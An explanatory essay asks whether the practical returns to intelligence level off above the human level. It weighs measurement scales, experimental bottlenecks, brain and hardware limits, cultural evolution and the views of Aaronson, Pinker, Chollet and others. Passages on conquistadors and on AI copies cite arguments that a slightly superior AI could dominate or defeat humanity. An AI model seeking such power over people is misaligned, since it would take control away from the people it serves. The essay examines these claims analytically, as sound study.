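# Do the practical returns to intelligence level off, and how far above the human level?

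## What it means for the returns to intelligence to level off

The returns to intelligence are the extra practical power an agent gains from more intelligence while its other resources stay the same. Intelligence here means the ability to solve problems and reach goals across many kinds of task. Practical power means what the agent can do in the world, such as build technologies, cure diseases or win contests.

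Suppose the best chemist and a mind a thousand times more capable each get the same laboratory, the same budget and ten years. The chemist might develop one new drug. The other mind might develop hundreds, along with materials that no chemist had thought to look for. Or it might develop only three, because it would still have to wait for clinical trials even if it picked the right molecules in the first week. A still more capable mind might add a great deal more, or nothing. Some people expect practical power to keep growing for as long as intelligence does. Others expect the gains to run out, either not far above the best humans or very far above them.

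"A thousand times more capable" is imprecise because intelligence has no agreed unit, so writers on the subject usually compare machines with people. A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best people, or large groups of experts, at nearly all cognitive tasks. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), adds that the system should reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. In *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson imagines a mind as far above the mathematician John von Neumann as von Neumann was above an average person.

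### From computing power to practical power

For more computing power to produce a practical result such as a cured disease, it has to yield more intelligence, that intelligence has to yield more success at particular tasks, and that success has to change something in the world. Forecasters of AI progress mostly study the first step. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute (hardware, spending and better algorithms multiplied together) grows about tenfold a year, but they leave open whether capabilities also grow exponentially or only linearly. Whether the returns to intelligence level off is a question about the later steps, that is, about what a smarter mind could do once it exists.

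Those later steps can fail separately. A chemist who predicts reactions better is more successful at a task, but that success can stop growing if avoiding the remaining errors would take information that nobody has. Even if the predictions were perfect, somebody would still have to make the molecule and test it before it could cure anyone.

Aaronson and the psychologist Steven Pinker debated this last step. In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, Aaronson (2022) proposed a simulated Einstein who thinks a thousand times faster than the real one. He wrote that this Einstein, given the physics of 1904, would reach special relativity in hours and general relativity a few days later. Pinker replied that speeding up scientists a thousandfold would not speed up science a thousandfold, because particle accelerators, space probes and clinical trials would not produce data any faster. The two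 claims are compatible, because much of the evidence needed for relativity was already available, whereas a drug trial has to collect its evidence.

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay on the good that AI might do, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed speaking of the "marginal returns to intelligence" as economists speak of the marginal returns to labour, land or capital. His example, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), is an air force, which needs both planes and pilots. Once the planes have run out, hiring more pilots does little good.

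A complementary input, like the planes, is something that intelligence needs in order to produce results. In the most extreme version, practical power equals the smaller of two numbers, intelligence x and experiments E. If E is fixed at 100, power can't rise above 100 however large x becomes, but raising E to 1,000 raises that limit to 1,000. So a claim that returns level off is incomplete unless the person making it says which other resources stay fixed, and a lot of apparent disagreement may come from people holding different ones fixed.

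### Slowing down and stopping

Returns to intelligence diminish when each further step in intelligence adds less practical power than the last. They level off when practical power approaches a ceiling that no further intelligence can raise. People often confuse the two, and a pair of formulas shows the difference. Let P be practical power and x be intelligence, and suppose for now that x can be measured in some unit.

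If an agent's power P is the base-10 logarithm of its intelligence x, then P rises from 1 to 2 as x goes from 10 to 100, and from 2 to 3 as x goes from 100 to 1,000. Each further unit of power requires ten times as much intelligence as the one before. But P has no upper limit, since an agent with x = 10ⁿ has P = n.

If P = Kx/(K + x), then P never passes K. With K = 100, power is about 9 when x is 10, 50 when x is 100, about 91 when x is 1,000 and 99.99 when x is a million. No value of x is enough for a result that requires a power of 101. When x is much smaller than K, the formula gives almost exactly x, so an agent far below the ceiling would notice hardly any slowing. This is one reason why evidence from a limited range settles so little.

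The contrast between a curve with a ceiling and one without is less clear in practice than in theory. If matter and energy keep x below, say, 10²⁰, then log(x) never passes 20, so even a curve with no ceiling has a highest attainable point. That point depends on how much intelligence anyone can build, whereas the ceiling K depends on what intelligence can do.

If returns do level off, we can still ask where the ceiling lies relative to people, and whether anyone can locate it by reasoning alone. Simple games show that knowing a ceiling exists doesn't settle where it lies. In noughts and crosses, ordinary adults reach the ceiling, because two careful players always draw. Chess also has a ceiling, because the game is finite and so there is some best way to play it. But this reasoning doesn't show how far the best play lies above the world champion. People began to find out only when they built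 programs that beat the champion and then measured how often those programs went wrong.

Someone can be sure that a ceiling exists without knowing where it is. Headroom is the distance between the best human performance and the ceiling. Most of the argument about superintelligence is about the size of the headroom, even when it seems to be about whether limits exist.

### How the choice of scale changes the curve

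So far we have treated x as if it had a unit, but it has none. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, separates two difficulties. First, people disagree about what intelligence is. The AI researcher François Chollet, for example, identifies it with how efficiently a system learns new skills rather than with the skills it has. Second, even if everyone agreed on how to rank all systems by intelligence, the ranking would not determine the distances between them. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, explains the second difficulty by comparison with temperature. One more degree Celsius is always the same increase in temperature, but no measure of AI capability has a unit that is constant in this way.

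Chess ratings illustrate the problem. In the model behind them, each player has a strength s, and the odds that one player beats another are the ratio of their strengths, so a player with twice your strength beats you at odds of two to one. The Elo rating, which chess organisations use, is a logarithmic measure of this strength, usually 400 × log₁₀(s) plus a constant. A 100-point rating lead means odds of about 1.78 to 1, or 64% of the points available in a long match.

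The computer scientist Ed Felten used chess programs' Elo ratings to argue against the idea of runaway machine intelligence. In *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), a post on the blog of CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, he put the programs' historical gain at about 50 points a year. His preceding post had charted the ratings since the 1980s and found a nearly straight line for more than thirty years, although computing power and algorithms had both improved exponentially. He concluded that exponential inputs had produced only linear progress.

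If we undo the logarithm, the same record of games shows exponential growth in strength. Fifty points a year means that strength grew by a third every year. Over thirty years that makes 1,500 points, or about 5,600 times the starting strength.

Felten knew about the other scale but defended using Elo because chess officials chose it to rate human players, and the United States Chess Federation sorts those players into classes that each span 200 points. Ord answers that one could just as well say that chess programs improve exponentially, and that there may be no fact about which description is right. Ord's argument seems stronger. Felten's reasons explain why players find Elo convenient, but they don't show that 200 points near the top represent as much extra ability as 200 points near the bottom.

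The same freedom affects any curve of returns. Suppose doctors have counted how many diseases each of four AI systems, W, X, Y and Z, can cure. Scale A numbers the systems 1, 2, 3 and 4. Scale B numbers them 2, 4, 8 and 16, so A is the base-2 logarithm of B, much as Elo is the logarithm of strength.

| System | Diseases cured | Score on A | Extra cures per point of A | Score on B | Extra cures per point of B |
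|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 1 | 1 | – | 2 | – |
| X | 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1.5 |
| Y | 9 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 1.25 |
| Z | 16 | 4 | 7 | 16 | 0.88 |

Both scales rank the systems in the same order, but each step up in intelligence yields more cures than the last on A and fewer on B. So "the returns to intelligence diminish" is not a definite claim unless we say how we measure intelligence.

Some scales of intelligence have a maximum score. The Legg–Hutter measure, which Genewein and colleagues use as a guide, scores an agent by its average performance across all tasks that a computer could pose, with more weight on the simpler ones. The highest score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that no real computer could run. A graph of practical power against intelligence on this scale would therefore end at AIXI's score, whether or not practical power had leveled off by then.

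### What does not depend on the scale

System Z cures sixteen diseases on either scale. If neither Z nor any possible system above it can cure a seventeenth, renumbering the systems won't make that disease curable. Whether some intelligence can achieve a given result is a fact about the world, and so is whether practical power has a ceiling.

Chess ability has a ceiling at perfect play, whether it is measured by Elo rating or by relative strength. Felten, writing for CITP, imagined a player, Alice, who makes about one suboptimal move in every hundred, in games of fifty moves a side. Roughly half of her games then contain no errors by her. Against a perfect opponent, she breaks even in those games and at worst loses the rest, so she scores at least a quarter of the points. That score corresponds to a gap of about 200 on the Elo scale, or to about a third of the perfect player's strength.

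The power axis needs more care, because people can relabel it too. Ord gives the example of a machine's reliability, which an engineer can report as the share of tasks the machine gets right or as the average number of tasks between failures. At 99% the machine fails once in 100 tasks, and at 99.99% once in 10,000. As the machine nears perfection, the first figure approaches 100% while the second goes to infinity. The levelling-off formula P = Kx/(K + x) can be rescaled in the same way. The quantity KP/(K − P) equals x exactly, so plotting it instead of P turns the flattening curve into a straight line.

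Ord calls two measures similar when unlimited growth in either implies unlimited growth in the other. Elo and playing strength are similar in this sense, but the two measures of reliability are not. It is therefore safest to discuss a ceiling in terms of a specific result rather than a score, such as an exact forecast of the weather on a given day next year, and ask whether any intelligence with the stated resources could achieve it.

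Putting the question this way also weakens one of Pinker's objections. In the debate that Aaronson published, Pinker accepts that a general factor of intelligence accounts for much of the variation among people on IQ tests. He compares it to an overall pentathlon score, which usefully summarises how athletes differ but doesn't describe any mechanism, and he thinks that extending this factor upwards to a superintelligence is fantasy. Even if he is right, we can ask, without assuming that intelligence is a single quantity, whether any machine or collection of specialised machines could find a cure for a certain disease.

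### Practical returns and self-improvement

A machine might also use its intelligence to build a better machine. The statistician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that this could set off an "intelligence explosion", in which each machine designs a more intelligent successor. Good's idea depends on what Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence explosion microeconomics*, called "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more intelligence results when AI developers, or AI systems themselves, use computing power and improved algorithms to design minds. Yudkowsky wanted each side in the debate to write down its curve of return on investment, so that historical evidence could count against it.

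That curve is different from the curve of practical returns, and either can flatten without the other. Suppose intelligence, x, grows at a rate proportional to its level, so that it rises exponentially with time. If practical power, P, equals log(x), it rises by the same amount every year. If P = Kx/(K + x), practical power levels off just below K while intelligence keeps growing exponentially. An intelligence explosion could then happen and still contribute little to chemistry after the first few years.

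The reverse can happen too. Self-improvement might stop early for lack of better chips, better algorithms or more training data, which are among the ceilings on intelligence that Ord lists, even though a slightly more intelligent machine would cure many more diseases. A stall in AI progress would then be poor evidence that the practical returns to intelligence had leveled off.

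## The view that more intelligence keeps bringing more technological power

People who hold this view expect each large gain in intelligence to bring technologies that lesser minds could not have produced. Few of them think practical power has no ceiling. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website for their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept that physics limits what a mind can be. But they think people are nowhere near those limits and machines could get close to them.

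Proponents of this view have to show that minds far more capable than human ones can exist, and that such minds could turn their ability into practical power. The evidence that they can exist comes from what we know about brains and computers. The evidence that they could gain practical power comes mostly from history and is harder to interpret.

### Why the human brain is unlikely to be near a limit

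In 2022, Aaronson asked Pinker why anyone should expect the human brain to be anywhere near the limit of what is physically possible. He argued that the brain had to fit through the birth canal, be light enough to carry around, and run on very little energy. Natural selection also did not favour a talent for algebraic number theory, because it did not help our ancestors survive.

Physics allows every brain that evolution could have produced under the conditions that shaped ours, and other designs too. The best problem-solver that physics allows is therefore at least as good as the best of those brains. The two could be equal only if one of the best possible problem-solvers happened to be an organ of about 1.4 kilograms that runs on 20 watts. Natural selection also favoured survival and reproduction rather than problem-solving, so our brains need not be the best problem-solvers even among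 those brains.

*There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, an essay on the limits of human cognition, lists some of the physical constraints biologists have found on brains. Smaller, more tightly packed neurons seem to handle complex information better, presumably because signals have less far to travel. But neurons in our cortex are already close to the size at which ion channels, the tiny gates in a cell's membrane, cause misfires by opening at random. Brains can't simply grow instead, because in a large enough brain signals would arrive too late for an animal that has to react quickly. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* also attributes the limits on adding or speeding up neurons to the nature of neurons themselves.

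This shows only that intelligence built out of neurons might be near its maximum. Transistors have their own limits, and there is no reason to expect those limits to cap ability at the same level.

Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine has asked why humans could not already be at the maximum level of intelligence, and the neuroscientist Erik Hoel has suggested that improving one mental skill tends to impair others. Hoel points to savants, who are brilliant at one thing and struggle with much else. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* answers that in most people mental abilities rise and fall together, and that some savants have no obvious deficits alongside their talent. That seems a good reply to the idea that greater general ability must always have a drawback, though it doesn't show how far general ability can go.

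Energy use may also limit machine intelligence. According to *Brain Efficiency*, an essay on computing hardware, how far hardware can improve on the brain depends on how close the brain already is to the physical limits of energy efficiency. If the brain is a million times less efficient than physics allows, hardware could keep improving for perhaps two decades after matching it. If the brain is already close to the limit, engineers will have used up most of the possible gains just by catching up. Superhuman minds would then be expensive but still possible, because a machine can draw far more power than a person. A one-gigawatt data centre uses as much power as fifty million brains.

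### Thinking ten thousand times faster

Machines could also surpass people by thinking faster, even if they thought no better. Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that a machine built from existing transistors could think 10,000 times faster than a person.

They begin with the fact that transistors can switch billions of times a second, while even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times a second. They then suppose that a computer needs a thousand transistor operations, one after another, to do the work of a single spike, the electrical pulse with which a neuron signals. If we take a round billion switches a second, the sum is:

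10⁹ switches per second ÷ 10³ switches per spike ÷ 10² spikes per second = 10⁴

At that speed a year of thought would take about 53 minutes, and a forty-year career would take about 35 hours.

Yudkowsky and Soares mean the figure of a thousand to be generous. The simplest digital brain would treat each neuron as either firing or silent, use fixed circuits to determine which neurons fired next, and run at the full speed of its transistors. But real spikes differ in strength and timing, and a brain with fixed circuits could not learn. So they suppose that hundreds of transistors record the strength of each spike, and that these transistors have to change a thousand times in sequence because other influences keep altering the spike along its route.

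This covers only passing on a spike. A neuron also has to combine its inputs to determine whether it fires. Yudkowsky and Soares say that scientists have not agreed on how many transistors this would take, though they would be surprised if it needed well over a thousand steps in sequence. If each spike took a million steps in sequence, the machine would think only ten times faster than a person, and at ten million steps it would have no speed advantage.

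The estimate also leaves out how much hardware the machine would need. A brain has roughly 86 billion neurons working at the same time, so a machine would have to process a great many spikes in parallel and move data between its chips fast enough to keep pace. Yudkowsky and Soares offer the figure as an illustration of what physics allows, not a forecast for any particular system. Even if it is a hundred times too high, such a machine would still think a hundred times faster than we do.

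Aaronson's example of a more intelligent mind was a simulated Einstein, sped up. He chose it because he didn't want to assume anything that might turn out to be impossible. If the brain is a kind of computer, then a simulated Einstein is possible in principle, and so is a faster one. Pinker objected that raw speed does little for a search through an enormous number of possible theories. But even before being sped up, the simulated Einstein would be as good as the real one at finding short cuts through those theories.

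### Copies and shared memory

A program is also easy to copy. Aaronson also imagines simulations of von Neumann, the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan and the novelist Jane Austen, running a thousand times faster than the originals and working with thousands of copies of themselves. He thinks they would soon be the main intellectual force on Earth. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that even AIs no smarter than people could come to rival humanity in numbers and resources.

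A thousand copies of an AI, each thinking 10,000 times faster than a person, would do ten million years of thinking in a year, but this figure exaggerates how useful the copies would be. If a thousand copies of one mathematician all get stuck at the same line of a proof, they are not much better off than one. To do better, they have to divide up the work, try different approaches and pool what they find. According to *Distilled—AGI Safety from First Principles*, a summary of work by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, the benefit of copying depends on whether the copies can coordinate.

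AI systems might be able to pass on what they have learned more easily than people can. A surgeon can't hand thirty years of practice to a student, who has to spend years acquiring the same skill. Every copy of a trained AI system starts with everything the original had learned. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect copies to be able to share their later experiences, so a lesson one copy learns could reach all the others.

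### From apes to people

The main historical evidence for what the extra ability would be good for is our own species. Human brains weigh about three times as much as chimpanzee brains, and the two lineages separated around six million years ago. Humans have since developed the technology to walk on the Moon, while chimpanzees use sticks to fish for termites. Stewart-Williams, in *How Culture Makes Us Smarter*, quotes Yudkowsky as saying that the rise of human intelligence "reshaped the Earth".

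The argument is that a modest change in brains caused a vast change in technological power, so another modest change might do the same. Calling the change "modest" is a weak point, because intelligence has no unit. Tripling a brain's mass might be a small step in intelligence or an enormous one. The more serious dispute is over whether the change in brains caused the change in power.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and others give most of the credit to culture. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) argue in *The cultural niche* that no individual is clever enough to work out alone how to live in even a single habitat. Their best-known evidence is Sir John Franklin's expedition, which set out in 1845 to find the Northwest Passage with two well-equipped ships and three years' food. Ice trapped the ships at King William Island in the Canadian Arctic, and everyone died. The Netsilik, an Inuit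 people, had lived there for almost a thousand years. Franklin's men had the same kind of brains as the Netsilik and about two years to work out how to survive, but they didn't know how to hunt seals through the ice or sew the right clothes. When Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the island from 1903, he asked the Netsilik to teach him, and he and his crew survived.

Knowledge can also disappear while brains stay the same. Boyd and colleagues describe an epidemic in the 1820s that killed the older, more knowledgeable members of the Polar Inuit, an isolated group in Greenland. The survivors had no kayaks, no fishing spears of the usual kind, and no bows. They remembered these things but couldn't work out how to make them. About forty years later, Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and showed them how, and the population began to grow again.

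The timing is also a problem for the argument from brains. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Joseph Henrich — Humans defeated smarter species with cultural evolution*, Henrich points out that Neanderthals had larger brains than the people who replaced them, and that human brains have shrunk over the last 10,000 years. He concludes that we have been getting dumber, but the evidence for this is weak, since by his own figure the correlation between brain size and IQ is only about 0.24. Still, nearly all the growth in human power happened in those 10,000 years, and it is hard to explain by better brains.

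### Learning from others takes intelligence too

*Limits to Learning*, an essay that applies Henrich's ideas to AI, describes the difference in individual intelligence between chimpanzees and humans as "small to none". This claim seems too strong, because psychologists have raised chimpanzees in human homes, surrounded by human culture, and none came close to learning language as a child does. Something about human brains lets culture build up in the first place.

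Boyd and colleagues accept that the average person is probably better than the average chimpanzee at planning, reasoning about causes and understanding other minds, but they don't think this is enough to explain our success. They attribute that to a uniquely developed ability to learn from others. But learning from others is itself a cognitive ability, and picking up solutions that others have found is part of being good at solving problems.

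Both sides can claim support from an experiment by Herrmann and colleagues, described in *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*. Children aged two and a half did about as well as chimpanzees on problems about the physical world, but much better on social ones. The human advantage at that age therefore seems to be mainly social, as Henrich would expect, but it is still an advantage in what brains can do. The children had most of their mental development ahead of them, whereas the chimpanzees were ten years old on average, so the result is weak evidence of how adults compare.

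Individual problem-solving seems to matter too. In *Cultural adaptation is maximised when intelligent individuals rarely think for themselves*, Miu and Morgan (2020) simulated populations whose members could refine existing solutions, combine them, or do both. How members learned made little difference on easy tasks, but on hard tasks the best populations consisted of highly intelligent individuals who seldom invented anything and mostly recombined what was already known. *Beyond social learning* (2021) also treats flexible thinking as no less important to the growth of culture than accurate copying.

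So the change in brains was probably necessary, but it made humans powerful through culture. A single human without culture would not be very powerful. The argument about machines depends on whether they could accumulate knowledge in the same way, and perhaps faster.

There is good reason to think that more intelligence will keep bringing more technological power. Henrich told the economist Tyler Cowen, in *Joseph Henrich on Cultural Evolution*, that larger and better-connected populations tend to have more advanced tools. AIs could form a larger and better-connected population than any human one. When Patel suggested this to Henrich, he agreed that it held "great potential", but he worried that identical AIs that copied each other perfectly might have too few sources of new ideas. Many innovations begin as copying errors or chance meetings, and shocks such as pandemics and wars bring new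 information into a society.

Boyd and colleagues tell a story that illustrates the worry. In 1824 a Greenlandic hunter named Jens Reimer wanted to steady his kayak so he could shoot from it, and he fixed a wooden plate to the stern to imitate a ship's rudder. It worked badly. Younger hunters copied him, but their versions were even cruder, and they hid them below the waterline out of embarrassment. The hidden plates kept a kayak straight enough to fire a gun from, and over the next fifty years they developed into the modern keel. A perfect copier would have reproduced Reimer's failure. But the developers of AI systems could add variety on purpose, and Henrich accepted that running many different versions might solve at least part of the problem.

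A single long-lived AI with a large enough memory might accumulate knowledge on its own, as a civilisation does across its members. People spread knowledge across a population because each person can hold only a little and eventually dies. *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning* reports that social learning reliably takes hold only among agents of middling capacity. Agents with very little information have nothing worth copying, and those with plenty hardly need to copy.

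### Could the jump happen twice?

The cultural account raises a harder problem for extrapolating from apes to people to machines. A species can go from accumulating no knowledge to accumulating some only once. After that, a newcomer that accumulates knowledge twice as fast reaches the same inventions in half the time, which is useful but a far smaller advantage than an astronaut has over a chimpanzee. On this account, the step from apes to people was so large because it crossed a threshold, and there may be no further threshold above us.

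Defenders of continuing returns can reply that "twice as fast" is far too modest. If machines accumulated knowledge a thousand times faster than people do, a century of progress would take about five weeks, and no new threshold would be necessary. But this works only if thinking and communicating are the slow parts of progress. *Limits to Learning* argues that the slow part is collecting data by trial and error. AlphaGo Zero, an AI system that taught itself the board game Go, overtook centuries of human experience in days because it could produce as much data as it needed by playing against itself. Data about the rest of the world is harder to get.

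Both replies have some merit, and which one applies depends on whether the relevant knowledge has been recorded. A machine that had read everything written about the Arctic would arrive on King William Island knowing much of what Amundsen had to learn from the Netsilik. If it needed knowledge that nobody had recorded, it would be closer to Franklin's position, although it could still reason much better than he could about whatever it managed to observe.

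### Small advantages and the conquistadors

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a small lead can be enough to dominate. They write that groups of people have repeatedly used fairly small advantages in science, technology and planning to gain control over other groups. Their example is the Spanish conquistadors, whose brains did not differ in any important way from those of the people they conquered. If differences in knowledge alone could do so much, a machine that also had a better mind ought to do more.

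Historians attribute much of Spain's success in conquering Mexico and Peru to disease and local allies. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with several hundred soldiers, and in the summer of 1520 the Aztecs drove him out of their capital, Tenochtitlan. Smallpox then spread through the city. Cortés took it in 1521 with tens of thousands of indigenous fighters, many from Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs. In Peru, Francisco Pizarro and fewer than 200 men captured the emperor Atahualpa in 1532, just after the Inca empire had fought a civil war.

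The diseases were not a product of Spanish cleverness. The alliances are harder to classify, because finding out who hated the Aztecs and winning them over took some skill. The alliances fit Patel's argument in *The mistake of conflating intelligence* that power comes more from the authority and trust that make people collaborate than from individual scheming. He expects AI to gain power mainly through automated firms that outcompete ordinary ones, rather than through a single mind that outthinks everyone.

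Spanish technology did not always bring success, either. Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida in 1528 and marched inland with about 300 men. Only four people from his expedition are known to have reached Mexico City, eight years later. The expedition had no ally like Tlaxcala, and its men, much like Franklin's crew, didn't know how to survive in the region.

Even if steel, ships, horses and planning fully explained the conquests, this would show only that better technology can bring power over others, not that greater intelligence brings better technology, since the two sides were equally intelligent. Contests are also a poor guide to whether the returns to intelligence level off. A sprinter can win every race by a hundredth of a second, and a machine slightly more capable than people might likewise win every conflict with them even if further intelligence added nothing. The conquests are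 therefore better evidence that a small lead could be dangerous than that more intelligence keeps bringing more power.

### How much is left to invent

Whether power can keep growing in absolute terms depends on how much technology remains to be built. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "technological maturity" for a state in which a civilisation has come close to the greatest feasible productivity and control over nature. Proponents of this view argue that we are far from that state, so a more intelligent mind would have plenty left to discover.

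Current technology falls far short of what is physically possible. The Earth intercepts more than 8,000 times as much power from the Sun as humanity uses. Bowhead whales can live for about 200 years, so a mammal's body can last more than twice as long as ours usually does, but no doctor knows how to make a human body last that long. Molecular machines that could build things as living cells do are a more disputed example. Past inventions suggest that people are bad at guessing which technologies are possible. Aaronson points out that to someone from a few centuries ago we would seem to have superpowers, such as being able to call up any of several billion people on a hand-held screen. This was always physically possible, but people had to learn how to do it.

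But thinking harder may not be enough to discover a feasible technology, which may also take long experiments, scarce materials or a great deal of luck. Bostrom's idea also supports growing returns only up to technological maturity, because a civilisation that has reached it has little left to gain from further intelligence.

The arguments about brains and transistors also leave open how much of the progress to technological maturity requires a superhuman mind. Ordinary people might get there on their own if civilisation survived for another ten thousand years. A superintelligence would then bring the same technologies much sooner, which would still matter enormously to anyone with a disease it could cure. If some of the technologies are too complicated for any number of people to work out, a superintelligence would bring things we could never have had without it.

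Minds more capable than ours, and better technology than we have, are very likely possible. How much a more capable mind would help with a particular piece of work depends on what slows that work down. Suppose a project takes people ten years, nine of them spent thinking and one waiting for experiments. A machine that thinks 10,000 times faster would finish in a little over a year. If people instead spend one year thinking and nine waiting, the machine would need just over nine years, and making it another hundred times faster would save less than an hour.

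## The view that returns level off near the human level

Other writers think a mind far more capable than ours would get little further than capable people do, even on purely intellectual work. Their reasons differ. François Chollet thinks smart people already learn almost as efficiently as anything could. Steven Pinker doubts that intelligence is a single thing that anyone could increase. Richard Hanania, a political writer, thinks most problems are so easy or so hard that extra intelligence makes no difference. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think chance limits how well anyone can do at many important tasks, and that people are already close to that limit.

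### A limit on how efficiently a mind can learn

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns experience into new skills. In posts from March 2026, which the economist Noah Smith quotes on his blog Noahpinion, Chollet calls it a "conversion ratio" and says it has a maximum. He compares making a mind more intelligent to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller. Once the ball is nearly round, more polishing changes little. Chollet grants that smart people fall slightly short of the maximum, and that machines will think faster and remember more. But he thinks people can already get most of those advantages from external tools.

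In theory there is such a maximum, since no learner can get more out of its data than the data contain. In *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, a reply to Chollet, Alex Towell identifies it with Solomonoff induction, an idealised way of learning that considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far, gives more weight to the shorter ones, and predicts accordingly. No real computer can do this, because there are infinitely many such programs. Real learners have to approximate, and one with more computing power can approximate better and so learn more from the same data.

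Towell agrees with Chollet that people come close to the maximum. His evidence is that they score about 85% on ARC, a set of puzzles that Chollet designed to test how well a system learns from a few examples. This evidence seems weak because Chollet built the test out of puzzles that people can solve, so we would expect them to score high wherever the maximum lies. The score doesn't show whether a better learner could have needed fewer examples or solved puzzles that no person can.

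Even if people are close to Chollet's maximum, it limits only how efficiently a mind learns, and a mind can still gain more skill by taking in more information. Suppose that the skill a learner gains equals its efficiency times the information it takes in, and that people have an efficiency of 0.8 where the maximum is 1. From 1,000 units of information, a person gains 800 units of skill and a perfect learner gains 1,000, only a quarter more. But a machine no more efficient than a person gains 800,000 units of skill if it takes in a million units of information.

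Small improvements near the maximum can also matter more than the picture of the ball suggests. If a proof or a design takes 100 steps, and someone gets each step right 99% of the time, the whole thing comes out right about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, that rises to about 90%. Small improvements in shape can matter too. The mirrors that the German company Zeiss makes for chipmaking machines are so smooth that, if one were as big as Germany, its largest bump would be a millimetre high. A mirror with bumps ten times higher would look just as perfect to the eye but would be useless for making chips.

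### People with tools

Chollet could reply that people also take in vast amounts of information, but collectively. In a 2017 essay he argued that most human intelligence lies in our civilisation rather than in our brains, and that our surroundings hold us back more than our brains do. Florent Crivello quotes his summary in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*. In his essay, Chollet also mocked the idea of intelligence as a superpower that gives its owner almost supernatural control over the environment. Yudkowsky answered, in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), that this was "a good description of a human from the perspective of a chimpanzee". He added that the civilisation of 2017 could be said to have magic from the standpoint of 1517.

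The second comparison supports Chollet's view at least as much as Yudkowsky's, because the magic came from accumulated knowledge and tools rather than from better brains. But this also means that a civilisation can have much left to gain at any given time, and it leaves open how much faster more capable minds would have made those gains.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They would rather talk about power, the ability to change one's environment, than about intelligence, and they attribute human power to technology. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people using AI.

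Put like that, the claim can hardly be false, since a person using an AI can do whatever the AI can do. If an AI designs a drug that no chemist could have designed alone, a chemist using the AI counts as matching it. This may matter for Narayanan and Kapoor's main concern, whether people will stay in control. It matters much less for the returns to intelligence, since the drug exists only because the AI was more capable than the chemist.

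Comparing AI with people who have every tool except AI is more informative. Towell argues that notebooks and databases let us store as much as we like, but we can still think about only a handful of things at once. Seven items have 21 pairs among them, while 500 have 124,750. Someone who writes down all 500 can look up any of them, but still has to work through their relationships a few at a time, and will probably miss a pattern that appears only when all 500 are taken together.

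His example is AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein. The shape depends on how hundreds or thousands of building blocks all affect one another at once. Biologists had worked on the problem for decades, with supercomputers, before AlphaFold largely solved it. AlphaFold learned from more than 100,000 structures that laboratories had already worked out, so this wasn't a victory of thought alone, as Towell makes it sound. But the biologists had those structures too, so on at least one important problem, people with ordinary tools fell far short of what was possible with the information they had.

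Towell also appeals to the "no free lunch" theorem, that no method of learning does better than any other when averaged over all possible problems. He infers that human minds can be near the best only for the kinds of problem our ancestors faced. One of Chollet's supporters cites the same theorem against superintelligence in a comment on the debate that Aaronson published. The theorem does little to support either argument, because the average includes worlds in which the future can't be predicted from the past, and in our world some methods are far better than others.

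### Is there one thing to increase?

Pinker objects that "superintelligence" is a concept like "superpower". Superman can fly, has X-ray vision and is immensely strong. We can imagine him, but no single kind of physiology produces all these abilities, and taking more steroids would not provide them. Engineers eventually built machines that fly and machines that see with X-rays, but each uses its own technology. Pinker expects the same of machines that think. He points out that since the 1970s computers have outdone people at parts of IQ tests, such as repeating long strings of digits, without bringing anyone closer to a cure for cancer.

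In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (The Technium, 2017), Kelly shares Hoel's view that mental skills trade off against one another, and he concludes that specialists will always outperform a general-purpose mind. He notes that machines as a group outperform humans at every physical feat, but that no single machine outperforms an average person at everything that person does.

Neither argument implies that practical power levels off, because the abilities we get from specialised machines can add up. Together, aeroplanes, cranes and X-ray machines have given us most of Superman's powers. Kelly expects roughly the same of AI, since he thinks new kinds of mind will help us solve problems we can't solve alone.

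Pinker may also be wrong that there is no general mechanism to improve. Aaronson answers him by imagining a nineteenth-century sceptic who hears about a device for talking to friends, playing music, reading books, keeping a calendar and doing difficult calculations. The sceptic asks why anyone would expect one invention to do such unrelated things, but the digital computer does them all. Language models are a more recent example. Developers trained them mainly to predict text, and they turned out to be useful for translation, programming and mathematics.

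Pinker's 2022 example, driving, partly supports him. He thought computers were years, if not decades, from driving better than people, and that success would come from engineering aimed at that one problem. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes self-driving cars as safer than human drivers. The engineering was mostly specific to driving, as he expected, but it didn't take decades.

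Narayanan and Kapoor share some of Pinker's doubts about the concept, and say that intelligence isn't well defined as a comparison between species, let alone measurable on one scale. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the forecasters at the AI Futures Project, cites a 2017 parody by Garfinkel and colleagues that purports to prove no machine could ever be larger than a person. Size isn't well defined either. A snake forty feet long and six inches wide may or may not be larger than you, depending on whether we go by length, volume or weight, but a jumbo jet is larger on any of them. This seems a fair answer to the charge that "far more intelligent" is meaningless, though it doesn't tell us what the more intelligent mind could accomplish.

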